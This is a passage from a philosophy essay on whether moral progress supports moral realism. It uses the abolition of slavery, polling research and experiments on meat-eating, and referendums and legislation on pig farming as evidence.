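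Blunden calls this process denaturalization. When people say that an institution is natural or necessary, they may mean that nobody could change it, that the drawbacks of changing it would be too great, or that whatever is natural is good. Blunden thinks the second belief did most to protect slavery. Experience of an alternative corrects this belief, and moral criticism that people had dismissed as unrealistic can then persuade them.

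But even where people could see an alternative to slavery, someone had to organize a campaign against it. About 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and more than a million signed petitions against slavery in 1833. Enslaved people had their own reasons to fight and did not need persuading that slavery was wrong. Nearly 60,000 of them rose up in Jamaica at the end of 1831, but heavily armed militias defeated them in eleven days. Haiti was the only place where a revolt by enslaved people ended slavery outright. In Britain's colonies, abolition therefore also depended on people who were not enslaved.

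Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, although most of the enslaved people it covered had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. Parliament also paid the owners £20 million in compensation and the enslaved people nothing. The law followed a change in British opinion, but people who still profited from slavery opposed it.

Argument, organization and a credible alternative all seem to have been necessary, though it is unclear how much each contributed. Blunden accepts that more accurate beliefs about costs are not enough. People also need moral reasons to want a change, and those with the power to make it must be able to afford the alternative. When an institution stops seeming inevitable, those who profit from it may start to defend it as morally right. Moral defences of slavery were quite rare before the mid-eighteenth century.

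When defenders of pig farming say that people have to eat meat, they often mean that the alternatives are too expensive or unpleasant. Trying other food could show them that they are wrong. But if they are right, learning more about the alternatives would only strengthen their view, because they are considering the effects on people. A critic would then have to persuade them that preventing the pigs' suffering was worth the expense or unpleasantness.

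### Arguments that spread and laws that signal

Pontus Strimling and colleagues used 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues to study which kinds of argument usually win, a question the history of a single reform cannot answer (*The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*, 2019).

One explanation of changing moral opinions starts from the finding that almost everyone is moved by arguments about harm and fairness, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. If people occasionally change their minds when they hear an argument of a kind they accept, a position with better harm and fairness arguments than its rival will gain support among both liberals and conservatives, though liberals will adopt it sooner. The bigger its advantage, the faster opinion should move.

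The researchers asked Americans which kinds of argument supported each position, and compared the answers with the polls. Their predictions fitted the data closely, including the unusually fast change in attitudes to gay rights. However, they collected these judgements after most of the changes had happened, and people may find it easier to think of good arguments for a position that has already become popular.

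If the same pattern holds for animals, the critic has an advantage, because the case against gassing pigs is mainly about harm. The defender also has harm and fairness arguments, such as the cost of food and the livelihoods of farmers. The model describes which arguments persuade people, not whether they should. A realist can say that harm and fairness arguments appeal to everyone because they identify real moral reasons, while an expressivist can say that they appeal to attitudes nearly everyone has.

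Laws may change people's minds in a different way, by showing them what others think. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) studied the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that same-sex couples have a right to marry. In an experiment before the ruling, people who read that the Court was likely to rule in favour thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, and became more supportive themselves.

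Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five rounds before and after the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. After the ruling, participants thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes had not changed. Many people had changed their minds long before. In Gallup polls, support had risen from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in May 2015, so the Court was partly following public opinion.

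A ban on gassing pigs might similarly convince people that others disapprove of the practice without making them disapprove of it themselves. In Bicchieri's terms, their expectations would change before their personal moral views did. This could still affect their behavior, since people often follow norms they do not support.

Conventionalists have to decide whether a practice becomes wrong when people come to think that others find it unacceptable but privately see nothing wrong with it. If it does, a court ruling could make a practice wrong almost overnight by changing what people think others accept, even if hardly anyone objected to it. If wrongness depends on private attitudes instead, a ruling couldn't do this, but a society's morality could then differ from its norms.

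### Huemer's argument from moral progress

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that the history of moral change is evidence for realism. He uses "liberal" broadly, for the view that people are moral equals, that individuals deserve respect, and that needless violence and coercion are wrong. His argument is roughly this:

1. Over the centuries, societies around the world have become more liberal on many different issues.
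2. Evolution cannot explain this, and nobody has given a good cultural explanation that does not involve moral truth.
3. The best explanation is that liberal values are objectively correct and people are gradually recognizing this.

His examples include the end of legal slavery, votes for women, the spread of democracy, and the decline of torture and of wars of conquest. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. In 1804 the American vice president killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over an insult, which would be unthinkable today.

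These changes happened much too fast for genetic evolution to explain them. Segregation laws in the American South lasted until the 1960s, and racism did not decline since then because racists had fewer children. Huemer accepts that culture explains why a child today grows up opposed to slavery, but he asks why so many cultures changed in the same direction. If each reform had a separate explanation, it would be a coincidence that they all fit one moral outlook.

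Huemer thinks some people in every period are slightly less biased than their neighbours. They notice a moral error, but their views usually stay close to what their society already believes. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions in the seventeenth century but refused to tolerate atheists. Once people had accepted his view, the next generation of reformers could go further. Huemer argues that reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and often have more influence.

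Huemer argues that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, then we could expect people eventually to recognize the injustice and abolish slavery. He does not claim that injustice physically causes anything. His argument would explain abolition if moral beliefs do tend to become more accurate, but someone who doubts that people can detect moral facts will doubt that too. Huemer defends the assumption by comparing morality to mathematics, as other non-naturalists do.

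### Rival explanations

The reforms on Huemer's list influenced one another, which makes it less surprising that they fit together. Campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments and methods from campaigners against slavery, and colonies that demanded independence quoted their rulers' own ideals. Countries also influenced one another through imitation, conquest and negotiation. Almost all countries endorse the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but they did not arrive at it independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had.

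Increasing wealth may partly explain the direction of change. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell describe moral concern for outsiders as a luxury good that becomes widespread and stable only when life is fairly secure. They predict that people will become less inclusive if harsh conditions return, or if many people come to believe they have returned.

Huemer objects that aristocrats were rich and secure for centuries without being liberal. But a whole society's wealth may affect values differently than an individual's wealth does. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, compares this to fertility, which is much lower in rich societies than in poor ones, although rich and poor people within a society have about the same number of children. Perhaps aristocrats stayed illiberal because everyone around them was poor. The post concludes that rising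 wealth fits the evidence about values better than gradual discovery of moral truth does. It also questions whether societies have converged, since opinions could all shift in one direction and remain just as far apart.

Trade and cooperation could have had a similar effect. People who deal regularly with strangers have more use for rules that protect strangers. Curry and colleagues suggest that societies rank moral values differently because they face different problems of cooperation. If so, values should also change when those problems change.

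Other critics question the choice of examples. People who list the reforms they approve of can easily see a trend towards their own values. The twentieth century also included two world wars and several genocides, although Huemer can treat these as setbacks in a longer trend. He says it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way, but industrial animal farming is at least an awkward case for this claim. It spread during the same century as democracy and votes for women, and some of the most liberal countries developed it first.

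If the critic is right about industrial farming, societies that were improving their treatment of people were also committing a new wrong on an enormous scale. Huemer could say that reformers have not yet corrected this bias, just as Locke never extended toleration to atheists, while a defender of industrial farming could say there was no bias to correct. Huemer defines the trend by how people treat one another, so it cannot show who is right.

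### Which accounts predicted these findings

A theory gains more support from predicting a result than from explaining it afterwards. The table shows which theories predicted these findings and how realists and conventionalists could each accommodate them.

| Finding | Who predicted it | Realist explanation | Conventionalist explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societies almost always approve of the seven cooperative behaviours | Curry and colleagues | The behaviours really are good | Lasting societies need norms like these |
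| The Hopi and white Americans judged cruelty to birds differently | Relativists expect some cases like this | At least one group was mistaken | The groups had different norms |
| Positions with better harm and fairness arguments gain support | Strimling and colleagues | These arguments identify real reasons | They appeal to principles people already share |
| A court ruling changed perceived norms but not attitudes | Tankard and Paluck expected the change in norms | A ruling is not evidence of moral truth | Norms can change before attitudes do |
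| Britain abolished slavery after wage labour spread | Nobody in advance | People lost an excuse for ignoring a wrong | A new norm became affordable |
| Liberal values spread to many countries | Nobody in advance | People discovered that they were correct | Countries copied each other and faced similar problems |

The most successful predictions came from theories about what causes people's moral views. Those theories are compatible with both realism and its rivals, so their success does not favour either side. Huemer instead uses moral truth itself to explain a historical trend, but he proposed this explanation after the trend had happened. His account also does not explain why arguments against slavery failed for two thousand years and then succeeded within a few generations, whereas Blunden's at least gives a reason for the timing.

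Future changes could provide a better test. If liberal values faded whenever people became poorer and less secure, as Buchanan and Powell predict, wealth and security would look like the better explanation. If liberal values survived long periods of hardship in many countries, Huemer's explanation would gain some support, though habit and good institutions might also preserve them. At present, the trend seems to be weak evidence for realism. It counts against the claim that moral views vary without any pattern, but several explanations other than realism fit it at least as well.

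### Progress without objective truth

Someone who rejects Huemer's explanation may still want to call abolition progress. Ordinary people don't seem to think that moral progress requires objective moral truth. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo, in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, questioned 384 Americans and found only a weak association between believing in moral progress and being an objectivist. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' agreement that there is moral progress concerning slavery averaged 5.5, while their agreement that history tends towards a more perfect moral world averaged 3.8.

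Relativists have difficulty explaining moral progress because they seem to lack a standard for comparing a society's old norms with its new ones. If each set of norms is correct by its own standards, the abolition of slavery was a change but not an improvement. In *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, Sodoma (2019) argues that some relativists can answer this objection. Relativists often picture a community as a harmonious whole, which makes it hard to see why its norms would change. Real communities contain conflicts, and some members suffer under the prevailing norms.

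Sodoma's standard of progress builds on Velleman's idea that some ways of life help people understand one another better than others do. Her main example of progress is closing a "hermeneutical gap", which exists when people lack the concepts to make sense of something that happens to them. Before the term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, for instance, many women found it hard to explain what was wrong with how their bosses treated them. A relativist can call the new concept progress because it helped members of the community understand each other, without claiming that it matched a moral fact.

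This standard could also count against slavery, since slave owners had to ignore or misinterpret much of what enslaved people told them. It is less useful for defending pigs, because they cannot give an account of their lives that people could misinterpret. A new concept might help the critic explain why farms distress her, but people would then have made progress in understanding her rather than the pigs.

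Rahel Jaeggi, a critical theorist, defines progress by how a society changes rather than by where it ends up. According to *Trust the Process* (Sauer 2025), she sees progress as a process of learning from experience that blocks certain kinds of regression. A society could then regress by making it harder for its members to learn. For example, several American states have passed laws against secretly filming inside farms, and a critic could use Jaeggi's view to object to these laws before anyone had decided how much a pig's suffering counts. But if people watched the films, thought about them carefully and still bought pork, the critic would need another reason to say that they had failed to make progress.

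## What disagreement about animal farming looks like in practice

Critics of animal farming who want people to watch footage from inside farms hope it will change viewers' minds, and then what they buy and vote for. Polls, referendums and experiments on meat eating give some idea of how often this happens.

### What people say

Philosophers are fairly evenly divided about eating meat. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked whether it is permissible, in ordinary circumstances, to eat animals and animal products such as eggs and milk. According to PhilPeople, 1,764 philosophers answered. Of these, 48 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that eating both is permissible, 26 percent that eating only animal products is, and 18 percent that eating neither is. A few chose more than one answer, but at least two in five thought it wrong to eat meat.

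These figures do not measure how many philosophers approve of industrial farming, because the question did not cover how the animals had lived. Someone who eats meat only from small farms could have chosen the most permissive answer and still agreed with the critic about gassing pigs.

The disagreement doesn't seem to be mainly about whether animals are conscious, at least for mammals. Of the 1,092 philosophers who answered a question about this, 89 percent thought at least some cats are conscious and only 4 percent rejected this. For newborn babies, the figures were 84 and 5 percent. The organizers did not ask about pigs, but anyone who thinks cats are conscious would probably say the same of pigs. Opinion on fish was more divided, with 65 percent accepting that they are conscious and 15 percent rejecting it.

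In a Eurobarometer survey published in 2023, 84 percent of people in the European Union said they wanted their country to protect farmed animals better, and 60 percent said they would pay more for products from farms that did so. Respondents could give either answer without having to pay more or change what they bought.

More radical proposals can also look popular, depending on how pollsters word them. In 2017, the Sentience Institute, an American think tank that studies how people's moral concern expands, surveyed 1,094 US adults. Forty-nine percent supported a ban on factory farming, 47 percent supported a ban on slaughterhouses, and 33 percent supported a ban on all animal farming. So at least 14 percent supported banning slaughterhouses without supporting a ban on all animal farming, which is hard to make sense of as a policy.

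Bailey Norwood, an agricultural economist at Oklahoma State University, doubted the slaughterhouse figure, so he repeated the question in another survey and got almost the same result. He then asked the supporters whether they had realized that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses, and about three quarters said they had. However, people may not like to admit overlooking something so obvious.

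Researchers at Rethink Priorities, which works partly on animal welfare, later tried a more balanced version, giving people arguments on both sides before asking about a ban. Fewer than one in five supported it. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, and "slaughterhouse" is an unpleasant word. If nobody mentions meat, people can say they disapprove of killing animals without considering how a ban would change what they eat.

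### What people eat

In a 2023 Gallup poll, only 4 percent of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1 percent vegan. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 75 percent said that they usually bought products from humanely treated animals, but the institute estimates that about 99 percent of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms. Most of these shoppers must therefore have been mistaken about what they were buying, or have thought that ordinary farms are humane. The second explanation has some support, since 58 percent of respondents thought that most farmed animals are treated well.

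Ignorance is a less convincing explanation of what ethics professors eat. In a survey published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked professors in five American states to rate how morally good or bad it is to regularly eat the meat of mammals, and to say whether they had eaten any at their last evening meal.

| Professors | Rated regularly eating mammals as bad (%) | Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal (%) |
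|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60 | 37 |
| Other philosophers | 45 | 33 |
| Other subjects | 19 | 45 |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have recently eaten their meat. They were no less likely to have done so than other philosophers. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, they also found that ethicists generally behaved no better than their colleagues. The exception was meat, which the ethicists objected to more and reported eating less of.

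People who condemn eating meat may still eat it for several reasons. Some are weak-willed. Others think that one person's dinner doesn't affect how many pigs farmers raise, or that eating meat is bad but not bad enough to give up. Schwitzgebel has suggested that many people, including ethicists, aim to be about as good as their peers rather than to be good. If so, people could become convinced that their whole society is doing something wrong without changing their behavior much, because they would still be no worse than everyone else.

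Conventionalists have to say what a society's norm is, which is difficult when a poll, a referendum and a supermarket's sales figures can all point to different norms. In Bicchieri's sense, a private opinion that nobody acts on or expects others to share is not a social norm. Most Americans therefore still live under a norm that permits eating pork from industrial farms, even if half of them would tell a pollster that such farms should not exist.

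### How people vote

A referendum is a better test than a poll because the result can change what voters pay for food. Since 2016, voters have voted on several quite different restrictions.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Minimum space for hens, calves and pigs, including on farms elsewhere that supply the state | 78 |
| California, 2018 | Similar rules, with more detailed space requirements | 63 |
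| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming within 25 years | 37 |
| Denver, 2024 | Close the city's only slaughterhouse | 35 (partial count) |
| Denver, 2026 | Ban foie gras | 67 |
| Washington, DC, 2026 | Ban foie gras | 73 |

The Swiss proposal would have required every farm to meet at least the organic standards that the country's main organic association set in 2018, and it also covered imported food. The government opposed it, arguing that Swiss law already protected farm animals well and that the change would raise prices. An early poll found a majority in favour, but support fell during the campaign. Basel-Stadt, which is almost entirely urban, was the only canton to vote yes.

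In November 2024, Denver voters rejected a proposal to close the city's slaughterhouse, which was losing by 35 to 65 percent in the count in Axios' *Live election results* (2024). In November 2026, they approved a ban on foie gras, the fattened liver of ducks or geese, which producers usually make by force-feeding the birds. *DC and Denver Voters Ban Foie Gras* (Roth, 2026) reports 67.4 percent in favour in Denver and 73.2 percent in Washington, quoting figures from the Humane League, a campaign group.

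Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, says both measures ban force-feeding and the sale of the resulting products. It also reports that Denver's voters approved 69 of 82 local measures between 2016 and 2024, and that Washington's approved all five of theirs. Local measures there usually pass, so the defeat of the slaughterhouse ban is the more surprising result.

Most people rarely or never eat foie gras, so they lose nothing from a ban. The slaughterhouse employed people in the city, and closing it would have been a more direct attack on eating meat. This pattern fits the model of the cage ban, in which a rule spreads only if concern for hens is large compared with what people would lose. It does not fit the idea that voters mainly compared how much the animals suffer, unless they thought that foie gras involves far more suffering than everything else they eat.

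People sometimes vote for a rule they have not followed as shoppers. In 2008, 63.5 percent of California voters supported an earlier measure against cages, when cage-free and organic eggs made up only a small share of egg sales. Economists call this the vote-buy gap. One explanation is that a single shopper who pays more for eggs can do very little for hens, while a law makes everyone pay and changes how farmers keep millions of birds. Another is that voters do not think about the price until they reach the shop.

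Roth mentions that French law protects foie gras as part of the country's heritage. A relativist could therefore say that selling it is wrong in Washington and acceptable in Paris, if the votes and the law reflect what people in each place really accept.

### Pigs in Congress and in the Danish election

California's Proposition 12 requires at least 24 square feet for each breeding sow and also applies to pork from other states. *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a fact sheet by the campaign groups Animal Wellness Action and the Center for Humane Economy, compares this with crates of two feet by seven. Pork producers sued, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the law. The producers' supporters in Congress then tried to override it with the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from restricting pork sales based on how farmers in other states house their pigs.

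According to the campaign group Rise for Animals' *TAKE ACTION* (2026), the House of Representatives passed a farm bill containing the override by 224 votes to 200 in April 2026. Members voted on the whole bill and could not remove the override separately. In September the Senate's agriculture committee approved a version without it, because its chairman did not think the bill could pass otherwise. Cameron (2026) reports in *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* that leaders of the two agriculture committees released an agreed text on 6 December, which also leaves out the override. Congress had not yet passed the bill and had until 11 December to do so as part of a spending package. Proposition 12 remains in force for now.

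Much of this argument was about foreign ownership, states' rights and farmers' costs rather than pigs. The campaigners' fact sheet begins with Chinese and Brazilian ownership of American pork companies. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican opponent of the override, defended states' rights and American farmers against "a Chinese pork giant". On the other side, the pork producers' president, quoted in an article on Senator Hyde-Smith's website, denied that the dispute was about animal welfare and complained that farmers "can't afford to raise pigs 50 different ways". If the override fails, sows in some states will have more room partly because Americans are suspicious of China. This illustrates why a law's survival is poor evidence of what people think pigs are owed.

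Kapoor (2026) reports in *Denmark's Frederiksen secures third term as prime minister* that pork farming dominated the campaign for Denmark's March 2026 election. About a fifth of piglets on Danish farms, more than 26,000 a day, die before they are weaned, according to the news site Sentient. Farmers have bred sows to have about 20 piglets at a time, although a sow usually has only 14 teats.

But Sentient also describes nitrate pollution from farms as a prominent campaign issue, and Nordic Labour Journal's *2026 Danish general elections* (2026) reports that climate policy became a major issue just before the vote. A Dane could therefore have voted for fewer pigs without caring about pigs. The election also had no clear winner, because the Social Democrats remained the largest party but had their worst result since 1903.

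In June, Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, formed a coalition with 82 of the 179 seats in parliament and said its programme would be good for animals as well as people. The plans include ending the routine docking of pigs' tails by 2030, keeping sows in groups rather than in permanent individual stalls, and temporarily halting the construction and expansion of conventional pig farms, according to *Denmark prepares radical reform of the pig sector*, published by the trade publication PigUA.info. The official list of ministers, *Regeringen Mette Frederiksen III* (Danish Prime Minister's Office, 2026), includes a minister for nature and animal welfare. The coalition lacks a majority, so it will need votes from other parties to pass these reforms.

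### How eating animals affects beliefs about them

Psychology experiments suggest that people's beliefs about animals' minds partly depend on whether they eat those animals. If so, the probability of suffering and moral weight are not as separate as they were in the example of the hen in a cage, where research could settle the first and only the second was in dispute.

In the first of three studies published in 2012, Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and colleagues asked people to rate the mental capacities of 32 animals. People tended to give lower ratings to the animals they considered more suitable to eat. This could simply mean that people avoid eating animals they think have richer minds.

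The second study tested whether the influence also runs the other way. Meat eaters rated the mental capacities of a cow and a sheep after reading that one would move to another field to graze and the other would go to an abattoir and be sold as supermarket meat. They credited the animal bound for slaughter with fewer mental capacities, although its fate gave them no information about its mind. In the third study, people wrote about how meat is produced while expecting to taste either meat or fruit. Those who expected meat lowered their ratings of the animal's mind more, and those who lowered their ratings more felt less bad.

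The researchers concluded that people who like meat but dislike harming animals reduce the conflict by judging the animals' minds to be less capable. In 2024 Tyler Jacobs and colleagues reported finding the same pattern when they repeated the first two studies with much larger samples. They did not repeat the third, which is the most direct test of the explanation.

People can also accept a fact about an animal's mind and treat it as irrelevant. In 2016 Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan told people about the intelligence of pigs, tapirs and an invented alien species. Participants counted intelligence in favour of the tapir and the invented animal, but gave it less weight when judging the pig. They did not eat tapirs, so recognising a tapir's intelligence did not call their diet into question.

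These findings count against the defender's judgement, though not necessarily against his conclusion. If he puts the probability that a hen suffers at 0.4, he may do so partly because he likes eggs. That is a stronger reason to doubt his judgement than the evolutionary arguments, which count equally against the critic. But a critic who has given up meat, and perhaps quarrelled with her family about it, has her own motive for believing that animals have rich minds. If the defender rests his case on the evidence about hens, the critic has to answer that evidence, not just question his motives for citing it.

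Meat eaters rarely begin with animals' minds when they explain why they eat meat. In research published in 2015, Piazza and colleagues found that between 83 and 91 percent of the justifications people offered were that eating meat is natural, normal, necessary or nice. Two of these are beliefs that Blunden thinks protected slavery, and the defender also calls pig farming "normal".

### Children

If people learn to rank humans far above animals, children should do so less than adults. Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom tested this in two studies with 622 participants, published in 2021. They asked adults and children aged five to nine whom they would save in an emergency, with varying numbers of people on one side and dogs or pigs on the other.

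Almost all the adults would save one person rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and often chose to save several dogs rather than one person. They valued pigs less than dogs, but most would still save ten pigs rather than one person. The researchers concluded that people probably acquire from their society the belief that humans matter far more than animals.

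Children may also not connect the animals they like with the food they eat. In a 2021 study, Erin Hahn and colleagues interviewed American children aged four to seven. About four in ten thought that bacon came from a plant, and most said that it was not OK to eat cows or pigs, though presumably most of the children ate both.

These results make it less likely that natural selection directly gave people the belief that humans come first, but they do not rule it out, because inherited traits can appear late. Children also learn more about people's lives as they grow up, such as their plans, their work and the families who depend on them. A child who would let a stranger drown to save ten pigs may not yet understand what the stranger would lose.

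The critic may think the children are unprejudiced and the adults have absorbed a convenient norm. The defender may think the children have not yet learned something true. Adults also have to teach children not to hit, and nobody thinks a four-year-old who hits people understands morality better than adults do. The studies are good evidence that preferences about animals change as people grow up, and some evidence that society changes them, but they cannot show whether the change is an improvement.

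### Norms against arguments

If people's preferences about meat follow social norms, those preferences should change when people come to believe that others are changing theirs. If moral arguments have some influence independent of norms, they should change people's preferences even where most others still disagree. Researchers have tested both predictions by looking at what people order for lunch.

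Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton published the best-known test of appeals to social norms about eating meat in 2017. Customers at a cafeteria on Stanford University's campus read one of three statements before ordering. Some read that 30 percent of Americans make an effort to eat less meat. Others read that 30 percent of Americans had started to make this effort over the previous five years. A third group read about something unrelated.

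| What customers read | Ordered a lunch without meat (%) |
|---|---|
| 30 percent of Americans now try to eat less meat, a change from five years ago | 34 |
| 30 percent of Americans try to eat less meat | 17 |
| Something unrelated | 21 |

Both statements about meat described a minority, so neither gave customers who wanted to do what most Americans did a reason to skip meat. The statement about change seems to have worked because it suggested which way the norm was changing. This is promising for reformers, who usually have to start as a minority.

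Later studies have not consistently found the same effect. Sparkman and colleagues put similar messages on the menus of restaurants and cafés and got mixed results, and any effects were much smaller. In a British experiment in 2021, Alaa Aldoh, Paul Sparks and Peter Harris found that telling people about the trend did not make them more interested in eating less meat. Even when such a message works, customers may take the trend as a sign that other people have found a good reason to eat less meat, much as Ayars and Nichols found that people treat consensus as evidence.

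Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) tested the second prediction by teaching philosophy. They randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large classes at the University of California, Riverside, to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students in both groups read an article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic with a teaching assistant.

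In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of the students who had studied meat ethics agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29 percent of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat ethics group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

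The receipts make this experiment more convincing than most, because students might tick a box to please a teacher but had little reason to buy a different lunch for that. Most students, even in the group that had studied meat, did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, so those who changed what they bought were not just following the majority opinion around them.

However, the lesson may have created a small norm of its own. Students spent most of an hour hearing classmates and a teaching assistant discuss what is wrong with eating meat, and may have concluded that people like them disapprove of it. The researchers say it is unclear which part of the teaching made the difference. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to have students read the argument alone and measure what they think their classmates believe.

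In a related experiment, Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave some American college students a 50-minute talk about how meat affects the climate and people's health. Those students' meat purchases were about 5.6 percentage points lower than a control group's, and were still lower three years later. But a student who gives up beef for the sake of the climate has not necessarily changed her mind about how cows should be treated, and she might eat chicken instead, which would mean more animals on industrial farms.

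Most attempts to change people's diets achieve less. Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur (2025) combined the results of 41 randomized studies, with about 87,000 participants, that measured what people ate or bought at least a day after the intervention began. The average effect was close to zero, at 0.07 standard deviations. The methods tested included appeals to norms and appeals to animal welfare. So neither prediction explains very well what people eat, since habit, taste and price seem to matter more than norms or concern for animals.

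The classroom experiment is still some evidence that moral argument can change people's opinions. The gap in opinion between American ethicists and other professors is weaker evidence for this, because people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists, and ethicists may also conform to one another's opinions.

Neither would show that the critic is right. If the students had read an equally skilful defence of pig farming and then bought more bacon, that wouldn't show that the defender was right either. To treat the students' change of mind as a discovery, a realist has to show that the argument they read is sound, which means defending its premises about how much a pig's suffering counts.
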